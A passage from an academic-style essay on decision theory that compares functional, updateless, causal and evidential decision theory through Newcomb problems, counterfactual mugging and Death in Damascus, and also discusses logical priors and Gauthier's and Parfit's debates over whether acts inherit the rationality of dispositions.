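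An agent can also avoid regret at every act and still have a poor plan. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees a fair coin land and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin, but has predicted her strategy, tries to guess how it landed. After heads, Up is clearly better. After tails, her expected payoffs are:

| Announcement after tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
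|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If the demon has predicted correctly, she won't regret either announcement, since 34 is more than 22 and 44 is more than 40. EDT recommends Down, which gets her 44 rather than 34. But if she says Down after tails, the demon knows that Up means heads, and she gets only 40 when the coin lands heads. If she always says Up, the demon must guess at random, and she averages 220 after heads. Over the whole game, the plan that includes Down is worth 42 and always saying Up is worth 127. Like counterfactual mugging, this problem isn't separable, because what she would do after tails affects what she gets after heads.

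### What to hold fixed when imagining otherwise

To regret an act, one has to imagine having done something else. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the regret argument by asking what stays the same in that imagined case. They raise this question when discussing dominance, the traditional argument for two-boxing. One act dominates another if switching to it, while holding the rest of the world constant, is sometimes better and never worse. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a causal theorist holds the contents of the box constant, so two-boxing dominates, and every one-boxer can regret passing up a free $1,000.

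Yudkowsky and Soares object that this means changing the agent's act without changing what her decision function outputs. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If one instead keeps the link between the function and the prediction fixed, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer, so she has nothing to regret. They argue that each theory has its own method of constructing alternatives, and therefore its own notion of dominance. Even refusing to smoke "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem if one compares acts as EDT does. So they don't think dominance can decide between theories.

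This answer is strongest in Death in Damascus, a story that Gibbard and Harper popularized among decision theorists. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her. Death has perfectly predicted which city she will be in and will be there.

An agent who follows CDT can't settle on a choice. If she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee, but once she expects to flee, she wants to stay. One proposal is that she should deliberate until she is 50.05% confident of staying, when the two cities look equally good to her. She still meets Death in one of them and wishes she had gone to the other, as she knew she would. The functional agent stays and saves $1,000. She doesn't think going to Aleppo would have saved her,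 because Death would have predicted that too.

Causal theorists therefore have trouble with premise 1 themselves. Arntzenius admits this, using the case of Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny thinks he almost certainly isn't one, so CDT tells him to press it. But only a psychopath would be likely to press it, so once Johnny decides to, he thinks he will probably die. Arntzenius responds that rationality governs how confident Johnny should be that he will press the button, not whether he presses it, though he concedes that this is odd. Other causal theorists drop premise 1, and so can't use it against FDT. They say that an agent may rationally do what she knows she will regret, as long as it has the highest expected utility on all her evidence when she acts.

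The functional answer is weaker once the agent has made a relevant observation. Suppose the woman who paid Omega asks what would have happened if her decision function had told her to refuse on tails. Omega would have predicted the refusal, but the prediction affects only what she would have received on heads. Since the coin landed tails, she would have $100 more. She can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about calculators and still conclude that refusing would have left her better off. To avoid this conclusion, she has to give weight to a heads outcome that she knows didn't occur.

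The same is true in Transparent Newcomb, where MacDermott and colleagues found that an agent who uses FDT's notion of dependence but updates on the full box takes both boxes. An FDT agent avoids the regret there by imagining that she would have seen something different. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal agents also imagine impossible things, such as proving a perfect predictor wrong. That is a fair reply to a causal theorist, but the woman who saw tails only has to imagine a coin that lands tails and an Omega who correctly expects her to refuse, both of which are possible.

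Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a critic can't use dominance or regret as neutral evidence. Their answer also removes the regrets that come from ignoring the predictor's skill, but not regret at an act whose result the agent could already see, unless she has some other reason not to hold her observation fixed.

### Paying to prevent one's own choice

Defenders of FDT can use premise 1 against their critics. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent learn that they will face transparent Newcomb, and that the predictor hasn't yet made her forecast. Both agents expect to take the two boxes, and would pay up to $979,010 for a binding contract to leave the $1,000 if they find box B full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had.

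A causal theorist can answer that she doesn't foresee making a mistake. She wants the predictor to expect her to leave the $1,000, and if she could fool it, she would happily take both boxes. She buys the contract because it is the only way to change the forecast. This coherently explains why she would pay, but it leaves her paying a great deal to stop herself from doing what she considers rational. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and another causal theorist, Simon Burgess, accept this sort of inconsistency over time as rational.

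Evidential theorists face a similar complaint. Weatherson recounts a two-step game from the philosopher Ian Wells in which an agent who follows EDT pays at the first step to limit her own choice at the second, and so does worse than one who follows CDT. Arif Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair because each agent knows which theory she will follow later, so the two have different evidence at the first step. Weatherson replies that the two also have different evidence in ordinary Newcomb, where the causal theorist expects an empty box and the evidential theorist expects a full one. If that makes a comparison unfair, evidential theorists can't cite their greater winnings in Newcomb in their favor either.

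### Paying not to know

An evidential theorist would also buy the blindfold in transparent Newcomb, despite Good's 1967 theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note about forty years earlier.

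Let K be the possible states of the world, A the available acts, and e the possible results of a free observation. An agent who chooses without looking can expect

max over A of Σₑ Σ_K P(K) × P(e | K) × U(A, K)

and an agent who looks first can expect

Σₑ max over A of Σ_K P(K) × P(e | K) × U(A, K)

The formulas differ only in the position of "max". Adding up the largest terms never gives less than the largest sum, so looking first can't be worth less than deciding without looking. The woman with the umbrella expects to lose 2.5 units if she must decide without seeing the sky and 1.6 if she can look, so looking is worth 0.9 units to her.

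Skyrms states the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must be sure that she will update properly and then choose the act that is best by her new probabilities. The observation must not disturb what it is meant to reveal. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The proof also uses unconditional probabilities for the states, so P(K) is the same in both lines whatever the agent does.

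EDT violates the last of these conditions, as it did in Schwarz's Newcomb Revelation. An evidential theorist's probability that the box is full depends on whether she looks, so no single value of P(K) fits both lines. She expects looking to go badly precisely because she is confident that she will update correctly and choose the best act afterwards.

A causal theorist wouldn't buy the blindfold, since she takes both boxes with or without it. But she would pay to avoid information in mechanical blackmail. Suppose she can arrange, before a perfect blackmailer makes his forecast, for someone to shred all her letters unread. He will foresee that she can't respond to a threat, so he won't make one, and the arrangement is worth up to $1,000 to her. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the observation interferes with the state, as with Costello's match, and the blackmailer sends the letter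 because she can read it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists never assign negative value to information. They are right in these two cases, because an agent who can see can still follow any plan open to a blindfolded agent by ignoring what she sees. A functional agent can leave the $1,000 whether or not she looks, and can ignore the blackmailer whether or not she reads his letter. But this holds only if the predictor reacts to how she would respond to what she sees. If the predictor left box B empty for everyone who looked, a functional agent would also pay for the blindfold.

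### Which regrets divide the two sides

In ordinary Newcomb and Death in Damascus, causal and functional theorists disagree about whether the agent should regret the act because they disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In counterfactual mugging, they can agree that the woman who paid after tails would have kept $100 by refusing. Paying was still the better policy before the toss.

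Someone who would have refused to pay can have regrets too. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her nothing, and she ends up with $10,000 less than someone who would have paid. She has no act to regret, because nobody asked her to do anything and she missed out on the money only because of what she would have done on tails. Critics of FDT can say that her regret has no bearing on how to choose, because she never had a choice to make. Defenders can say that it matters more than the payer's regret, because it is a hundred times as large and was just as likely. Each side accepts the regret that the other wants to avoid, and neither regret gives someone undecided between the two standpoints a reason to choose one.

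## Beforehand at what moment, and by whose probabilities?

The woman who paid Omega can defend her policy by saying that its expected value before the coin toss was $4,950. She would have calculated the same figure an hour after the toss if nobody had yet told her the result. A minute after Omega told her, she would have calculated a loss of $100. A defender of the best plan therefore has to choose a moment and explain why the probabilities at that moment should guide someone who now knows more.

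Demski's standard for UDT, the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior, makes the choice of moment and probabilities explicit. In a reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski applies it to a single-player extensive-form game, a tree in which each fork is either a chance event or a choice by the player. A plan is subgame-optimal if it is the best one from every point in the tree, including the start. UDT requires only that the plan be best from the start.

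This standard is exact once somebody has drawn the tree. But Nesov's story opens with Omega announcing tails, and if the tree began there, UDT would keep the $100. To get $4,950, we have to add an earlier point where heads still had a probability of one half. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski admits that people "extrapolate" this prior from the story, and thinks the step deserves much more study.

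Demski starts the tree early because the story includes the other outcome and its odds. That is a good reason for a theorist who wants to compare agents, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to defer to those odds. She normally trusts her present probabilities over her old ones because they take more into account.

The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* finds the missing authority in something like "cooperating with your past self". We recognise that kind of authority when someone keeps a resolution. But Nesov stipulated that the woman had never heard of the game until the coin had landed, so her past self had made no plan for her to keep. We can still ask what her past self would have wanted, but then we have to decide how far back to go and what to assume she knew then.

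### Causal and evidential plans

Evaluating policies from an earlier moment doesn't always make causal and evidential theorists agree, as the earlier example of a predictor who reads an agent's DNA at birth showed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent plans at twenty for an ordinary Newcomb problem at thirty, evidential theorists will value a policy of one-boxing at $979,000 more than two-boxing, while causal theorists will value two-boxing at $1,000 more.

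In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues note that one could consider this case from a standpoint before the agent's birth and imagine her choosing her own genes. From there, the causal calculation also favours one-boxing. The two calculations agree as long as the standpoint is early enough that every connection between the agent's policy and the rest of the world is causal.

A causal theorist can object that nobody has ever occupied such a standpoint, and that arguing from it proves too much. If the lesion in the smoking lesion problem is inherited, someone choosing her genes before birth would choose those of a non-smoker, because they would probably spare her the cancer. A causal theorist who judged policies from that point would therefore have to favour a policy of not smoking. Early in their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT for giving that answer.

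The evidential calculation also depends on when it is made. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Suppose half the players are Scottish, 80% of Scots and 20% of the English one-box, and the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. If an agent sets aside her own nationality, one-boxing is evidence that she is Scottish, so it is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000. If she takes her nationality as known, her choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Neither calculation uses anything she observes in the problem, and they differ only in how much of her prior knowledge she sets aside.

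According to MacAskill, FDT would treat nationality as a mere statistical regularity and take both boxes, which he counts against the theory because it was supposed to deliver one-boxing. Demski replies that it isn't clear we should one-box against such a crude predictor, and separates "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that FDT's idea of the best plan differs from both the causal and the evidential ones. The three ideas usually agree in the standard stories because the predictor models the agent's reasoning, and does so after the moment when we imagine her choosing a policy.

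### A causal theorist who can rewrite her own rule

An agent who follows CDT learns on Tuesday that she can permanently rewrite her decision rule that day. She also knows she will face two ordinary Newcomb problems on Friday, each with a different predictor who is right 99% of the time. One predictor scanned her brain on Monday, and the other will scan it on Wednesday.

For the second problem, she writes a rule to take one box. Wednesday's scan will pick up whatever she writes on Tuesday, so the rule causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. For the first problem, she writes a rule to take both boxes. As she sees it, Monday's scan is over, so whether she gets the million is already settled, and this rule will earn her an extra $1,000. She knows that the Monday predictor very probably foresaw the rule and will leave the box empty, but this doesn't change her mind, for the same reason that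 it doesn't change a two-boxer's mind on the day of the choice.

The table gives the expected winnings by the evidential reckoning, for an agent with each rule.

| Rule on Friday | Scanned on Monday | Scanned on Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The rule she writes on Tuesday | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

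A causal theorist would dispute the comparison in the Monday column, because on Tuesday she thinks switching from her own rule to FDT would cost her exactly $1,000.

The date of the forecast matters only because it affects whether her rewriting can influence the forecast. If someone makes a forecast on Thursday from Monday's scan, she will still take both boxes. Similarly, the trading system in retro blackmail could not influence the researcher's forecast by rewriting itself, because he worked from a copy of its original code.

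Soares and Fallenstein argue that, under CDT, an agent at any time *t* should rewrite itself so that from then on it does whatever would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *t*. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. Before the copying, the agent should rewrite itself as a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will do better than if they defected. After the copying, each can still rewrite itself, but under CDT neither should, because one's decision has no effect on the other. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but the causal calculation holds different facts fixed.

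Once our agent has rewritten herself on Tuesday, she keeps judging everything from Tuesday's standpoint, so she has no reason to rewrite herself again. But she got the chance on Tuesday only by accident. If it had come on Sunday, she would have bound herself to one-box in both problems and done as well as the functional agent.

Her new rule also depends on what she knew on Tuesday. Suppose Omega has already tossed its coin and will examine her on Wednesday. If she hasn't heard the result, she will bind herself to pay on tails, because the policy is worth $4,950 to her. If she has heard that it was tails, she will bind herself to refuse. A functional agent pays in both cases. So the two theories can disagree about what the agent should treat as known, as well as which connections between her policy and the world should count.

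Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They give a theory some credit if it recommends its own replacement as soon as possible, because it exposes its own flaws, but they consider it a poor candidate for the true theory of rational choice. Demski adds that, for many later problems, CDT and EDT would each recommend FDT over themselves, while FDT would recommend itself. The Tuesday calculation supports the first half of this argument, since CDT does recommend giving up CDT. But the rule it recommends instead differs from FDT whenever a predictor has already assessed the agent. If CDT's recommendation against itself is evidence, so is its implication that FDT would waste $1,000 on Friday.

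### A coin made of mathematics

So far the agent has only had to set aside things she learned by looking or being told. Omega can also use a digit of pi instead of a coin, as in Carlsmith's version, discussed earlier. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads. The ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is 8, so Omega asks for $100.

To someone who hasn't worked out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so paying is worth $4,950, as before. Once she has worked out that it is even, she is being asked to give up $100 for the sake of a case that was never possible, because the digit, unlike a coin flip, could not have come out differently.

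It is not obvious what Omega would be predicting. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have had to find out how she would respond if it were even. It might run a copy of her and tamper with the copy's arithmetic so that the calculation comes out even. Or it might ask an untampered copy, who can check the digit for herself.

The two methods favour different policies. Consider an agent who checks the digit whenever Omega asks for money, pays if it is odd and refuses if it is even. Suppose the copy is untampered. If the digit is odd, the copy sees this and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000. If it is even, she refuses and loses nothing. Beforehand the policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. With a tampered copy the policy is worth nothing, because the copy always concludes that the digit is even and refuses. The agent can then collect on odd only if she would pay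 even after calculating that the digit was even.

Tampering with a fact is also harder to understand the more basic the fact is. We can imagine changing one line in a program that looks up a digit of pi. But if Omega asks what she would do if zero were odd, the answer depends on how much else Omega changes to accommodate that, and two honest Omegas could reach different answers.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* presents an argument that an agent should pay Omega regardless of what it later works out. An AI system that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program to deal with Omega on its behalf, and the program will have all the computing power it needs. Deciding whether the program should pay when asked amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The system should accept, and to be consistent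 it must go on paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would therefore need an unchanging "logical prior", which raises the question of what such a prior could possibly look like.

A commenter on the same post objected that if the fact were as simple as 1 = 1, no earlier self would have agreed to pay, because she would already have known the answer. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from a similar contrast between "stupid" and "smart" agents. An agent who can't compute the digit should agree to pay, but it is much less plausible that an agent who finds the digit obvious should.

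Most people fall somewhere in between. Anyone with a laptop can find the ten-thousandth digit of pi in a moment. Someone who memorised it as a child may already have known it by the time she could understand Omega's offer. If we set aside only what an agent has worked out since hearing the offer, she refuses and her neighbour, who computed the digit on a laptop, pays, although both now know it. If we set aside all of mathematics, both should pay, but then neither can calculate the expected value of paying, which requires multiplying $10,000 by one half.

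An ordinary coin avoids this difficulty because we can use the moment before the toss. The same is true if Omega picks at random which digit of pi to use, since we can use the moment before the pick. If the digit was fixed in advance, there is no such moment to use.

### When the prior is wrong

Demski, who had defended UDT's standard against MacAskill in 2019, later raised a problem for it. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Omega returns to an agent every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 in each week that she would have paid on tails. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good as the first. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000, and under UDT she should keep paying. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will feel like fools by then, particularly if Omega used a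 digit of pi instead of a coin.

The prior in that story may be sensible, but in another of Demski's cases it is not. An agent starts out believing she has a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on what she sees. In fact she lives on Earth, where she meets Omega. By her prior, a policy of paying Omega is worth half of $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards would give her. If they would give her more than $4,950, she refuses Omega, and she still refuses after fifty years on Earth without seeing a lizard.

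Even if she initially gave Lizard World one chance in a million, a reward worth $5 billion would be enough. A prior broad enough to let an agent learn about an unfamiliar world will contain a great many possibilities like this one, and Demski thinks it very implausible that none of them would interfere.

UDT's defenders can answer most complaints about bad priors as Demski answered the sandwich objection, by saying that a good policy already includes learning. If a woman has moved to a wet town that she expected to be dry, the policy "carry an umbrella if it has rained most days this month" will serve her well, and she could have seen its merits before she moved. But this answer works only if the worlds her evidence has ruled out cancel from her calculation, as liking avocado did in the sandwich case. They cancel, however badly her prior weighted them, if her present act doesn't affect her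 utility in them. Lizard World doesn't cancel, because the lizards reward her for what she would do on Earth, so it keeps its original weight whatever evidence she sees. The defence therefore succeeds in separable problems, where UDT isn't needed, but in the problems that divide UDT from its rivals, the agent remains exposed to every error in her prior about the worlds her present act could affect.

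Demski considers a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent follows UDT but with a prior that gradually catches up with her evidence. If the prior lagged a year behind, she would pay Omega for any new toss. If Omega kept asking about the same toss, she would pay about 52 times, a total of $5,200, and then stop.

An imaginary opponent in Demski's post objects that this agent is inconsistent over time. During the first year she would want to bind herself to keep paying, just as a CDT agent wants to bind herself before a predictor's scan. The opponent adds that UDT departs from what looks best locally only for a good reason, and that Eventual Learning requires agents to ignore such reasons after a while. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Nobody has proved that an agent who follows UDT would keep following it. If we can see that a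 broad prior would make her serve imaginary lizards, she may see it too and rewrite herself. This possibility weakens the argument from self-endorsement, but Demski offers it as a conjecture and doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

### Priors that nobody ever held

It is also unclear which prior is the agent's own. Demski imagines building an AI system to act for us when we can't tell which of two probability distributions is the human prior. The system could find out, but acting on a half-and-half mixture of the two would end in catastrophe. Demski's opponent agrees that the system should find out first and then use the right one. But people are in the same position, since none of us can write down the probabilities we started with. Demski concludes that we are trying to discover which prior is *correct*, and that asking which prior to use with UDT commits us to some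 standard for priors beyond their being ours.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents whose prior left out a possibility. When such an agent first thinks of it, she can't update on it in the usual way, because she had no probability for it. They propose that she construct a new prior that includes it, and then follow the plan that would have been best by that prior. Suppose a woman has resolved to pay Omega and then hears for the first time of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing. She asks how likely she should have thought each of them at the outset, and she may drop her resolution.

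This repair is sensible, but it changes what the ex ante standpoint is. The woman is no longer following a plan that an earlier self would have made, because no earlier self had those probabilities. She is using her present judgement to decide what she would have planned at the start had she been better informed, while ignoring her present judgement that the coin landed tails. As Macé and colleagues recognise, the repair may also leave her open to manipulation, since someone could bring a possibility to her attention just to change her plan.

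Wei Dai, whose 2009 post began the updateless approach, has raised a doubt about whose utility goes into the sum. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Dai supposes that the predictor in Bomb also showed a bomb to its simulation of the agent, so that she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent might reason that she should take Right, because if she is the simulation she will vanish whatever she does, and if she is real, Left will burn her to death. UDT can't represent this reasoning, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world, which don't mark any person as "me". In effect, an agent who follows UDT has to care about her copies. Dai saw no great harm in that for a machine, which needn't have selfish values, but thought that human beings plausibly do. Dai has since expressed real uncertainty about whether UDT is on the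 right track, and lists selfish values and the extension to logical facts among its unsolved problems.

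## Is the question about acts or about the dispositions behind them?

Critics and defenders of FDT may be answering different questions about the woman whom Omega asks for $100. Critics ask what she should do now that the coin has landed tails, while defenders ask what sort of person it was good for her to be. If so, both sides could be correct, because she could be right to be the sort of person who pays even if paying now is wrong. MacAskill proposes a resolution like this near the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

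### Acts, dispositions and rules

Moral philosophers assess many things besides acts, including characters, rules and dispositions (settled tendencies to choose in a certain way). MacAskill calls anything a theory assesses an "evaluative focal point". A theory can assess something directly, by its own consequences, or indirectly, by its relation to something else. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, assesses sets of rules by their consequences and an act by whether it conforms to the best set. On that view, the right act may have worse consequences than another act available to the agent.

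MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard for whether a choice is correct, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie.

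Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria that assess acts directly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly that people who run FDT fare better over their lives, which MacAskill reads as a claim about the best decision procedure. If he is right, it is odd to compare the three theories as rivals. He adds that none of them would be the best procedure for a human, because nobody's brain could do the calculations at every moment.

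MacAskill's alternative is to apply one theory to everything. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right option is the one that maximises expected utility, whatever we are assessing. Global CDT calculates that expected utility causally. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can then be right both to defect and to be a person who cooperates. Being a cooperator benefits someone who will face many such dilemmas, for instance, or whose character other people can recognise when they choose partners. MacAskill says similar things hold for blackmail and for Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" because nothing is both rational and irrational. The act is irrational, but it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have.

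### Dispositions and the moment of assessment

Suppose nothing else in the hitchhiker's life depends on whether she pays the driver. In the desert, being someone who would pay is worth $979,010 more to her than being someone who would keep the money, but once she is in the city, it is worth $1,000 less. The driver has already judged her, so she would now gain by changing her disposition, even if only for the minute she spends at the cash machine.

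Assessing the act gives the same pattern. If she could sign an irrevocable payment order in the desert and show it to the driver, she would, but she would not sign one in the city. So Global CDT's verdict depends on when she makes the assessment, not on whether she assesses the act or the disposition. Likewise, in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist who asks what sort of person to be after the predictor has left will conclude that she should be a two-boxer.

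MacAskill's distinction matters when a disposition has effects beyond any single act, as honesty usually does. But the cases that divide the two sides exclude those effects. The agent in Bomb, for example, will never meet anyone again. Saying that she has the right disposition but does the wrong thing is then another way of saying that her plan was best beforehand and leaves her worse off afterwards.

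The July 2026 post on commitment raises a related difficulty about counterfactual mugging with a predetermined result, such as a digit of pi. Once someone knows that the digit is even, Global CDT gives no weight to what a disposition would have earned if the digit had been odd. It therefore won't recommend even having a disposition to pay, unless she formed it before she knew the digit was even.

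### Theories that judge the act by the disposition

Other philosophers had already argued that the merit of a disposition carries over to the acts that come from it. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to behave morally. He argued, as MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards others who share it, and then rational to act on it.

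Gauthier called people with this disposition constrained maximisers. They keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who would keep theirs, whereas a straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever breaking it would serve her better. He assumed that people are "translucent", so that others can often tell which kind they are dealing with. People therefore let constrained maximisers into profitable agreements and keep straightforward maximisers out. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she could with any other disposition, and that an act is rational if it results from a rational disposition.

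Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, restates the last step in terms of plans. If at some time it maximises expected utility to follow a plan that includes a later act, the agent should perform that act. But "some time" is too vague. Suppose one psychologist gives people $1 billion if she predicts that they will later accept $1,000. A second psychologist then gives them $1 million if he predicts that they will refuse it. Each is right 90% of the time. Before either prediction, a plan to accept is worth about $900 million and a plan to refuse about $101 million. Between the two predictions, with the first prize already settled, a plan to accept adds $101,000 and a plan to refuse adds $900,000. On this principle, the agent should therefore both accept and refuse. Greene would judge every plan from the beginning, either of the agent's life or, as Greene prefers, of everything.

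In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the relevant moment is when an agent sees that a plan maximises expected utility. She then resolves to follow the plan, and later does what it prescribes because of that resolution. A resolute hitchhiker resolves in the desert to pay, and later pays. But as Greene points out, someone who first hears of a prediction after it has been made could not have resolved anything beforehand. The woman in Nesov's story learned about the game only after the coin had landed, so under resolute choice she keeps her $100. McClennen mentioned in a footnote that one might use the resolutions an agent *would* have made, but he did not develop the idea.

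Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, does develop it. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem that an agent could face. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. The agent's initial probabilities are ic, and her initial utilities are iu. The colon can stand for either a causal or an evidential connection between the strategy and the world. Cohesive decision theory requires her to perform the act picked out by a strategy with the highest total. She needs no willpower, foresight or past resolution, because the rule prescribes whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. This is the ex ante standpoint, set out in a philosophy journal a year after Wei Dai's post.

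Greene objects that the causal version can fail if "initial" means "before she had any evidence at all", because she would then not know the date. Planning to pay a near-perfect predictor $1,000 causes her to receive $1,000,000 only if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. She would therefore favour the plan only if she thought the chance of that was at least one in a thousand. If the price were $500,000, she would have to think the chance was at least one in two. The evidential version avoids the problem, since her strategy is evidence about the prediction no matter when the predictor makes it.

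Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier and Meacham among those who explored similar ideas before them. They describe FDT in terms close to Meacham's, writing that their agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". Precommitting separately for each problem takes foresight and can cost money, and they think a good theory should make it unnecessary. They also present FDT as "the normative principle for action". So they mean it as a criterion for choices, and it competes with CDT, even though much of their evidence concerns how well its followers fare.

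### Parfit's robber

Parfit thought it was a mistake to infer that an act is rational because it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anybody. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

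Gauthier answered that these acts are rational, since they help to persuade the robber that threats are useless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the story to get around this answer. The robber now sees the man swallow the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's principle, burning them is still rational, because the act comes from the best disposition for the man to have at that moment. Parfit found this very hard to believe, and most readers will too.

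FDT does not have this consequence. A functional decision theorist asks what depends on the output of a decision function. The robber is reacting to the drug, so he will leave whether or not the agent burns the manuscripts, and by FDT's standard burning them is a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of what the agent will decide, not to how she decides it. The robber case therefore refutes the general claim that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. It leaves open the narrower claim that an act is rational if the best policy prescribes it for that situation.

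Parfit's other case is closer to the debate over FDT. Two people are on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other her slave, so he makes himself disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. The case is like mechanical blackmail, except that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

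Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the man to ignore the threat and die. He later added the condition that the man must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replied with a case in which the disposition once saved the man's life and rescuers have just landed on the beach. If the man hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. Yet under Gauthier's amended principle he should let himself be blown up, because the past benefit outweighs the present loss.

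Gauthier could escape by requiring the disposition to be good for the man when he acts on it, but then he would lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement. When the time comes to keep it, they would often do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. So Gauthier has to decide when to assess a disposition, just as a defender of the best plan has to decide when to assess a plan.

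The policy view handles the rescuers better, because a policy can prescribe one response to threats made before the rescuers land and another to threats made afterwards. If the man would give in after they land, his companion will threaten him then and he will lose a coconut. If he would refuse, he will die whenever she threatens him by mistake. Suppose his life is worth $10 million to him and the coconut $10. Refusing is then the better policy only if the chance of a mistaken threat is below one in a million. Before the rescuers land, refusing protects his freedom, so a much larger risk may be worth taking.

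### Does the best policy make its acts rational?

In a dispute with the philosopher David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier gave another argument for his step. Both accepted that intending to retaliate could be rational, since the intention might prevent an attack. Lewis denied that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed. Gauthier replied that we cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

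Parfit answered that the policy needs only the intention or disposition to work, and that the acts that follow are unwelcome side-effects. That is certainly true of the man who took the drug. It is less convincing for transparent Newcomb, where the predictor forecasts the act itself. If she is perfect, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full one. Greene adds that the agent's reasons, good or silly, make no difference to the predictor, who fills the box only for people who will leave the $1,000.

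Because the forecast is so closely tied to the act, the agent cannot plan to take both boxes and still expect the million. But a fallible predictor may mistake a two-boxer for a one-boxer, and the close tie does not show that she then loses anything by taking both boxes once the million is in front of her.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory than if they accepted the standard one, on which an act is rational if it is best for the agent. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it recommends believing Gauthier's. Parfit adds that if a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie who wears a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false.

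The same objection applies to the FDT paper's example of the beloved daughter. Parfit would not find it strange for parents to hope that she follows an incorrect theory, because a false theory can be good for the people who believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that FDT's advantage comes from what its followers do, so the demon's prizes for beliefs are irrelevant. That reply is fair, but it only shows that FDT's followers carry out good policies, which most critics already accept.

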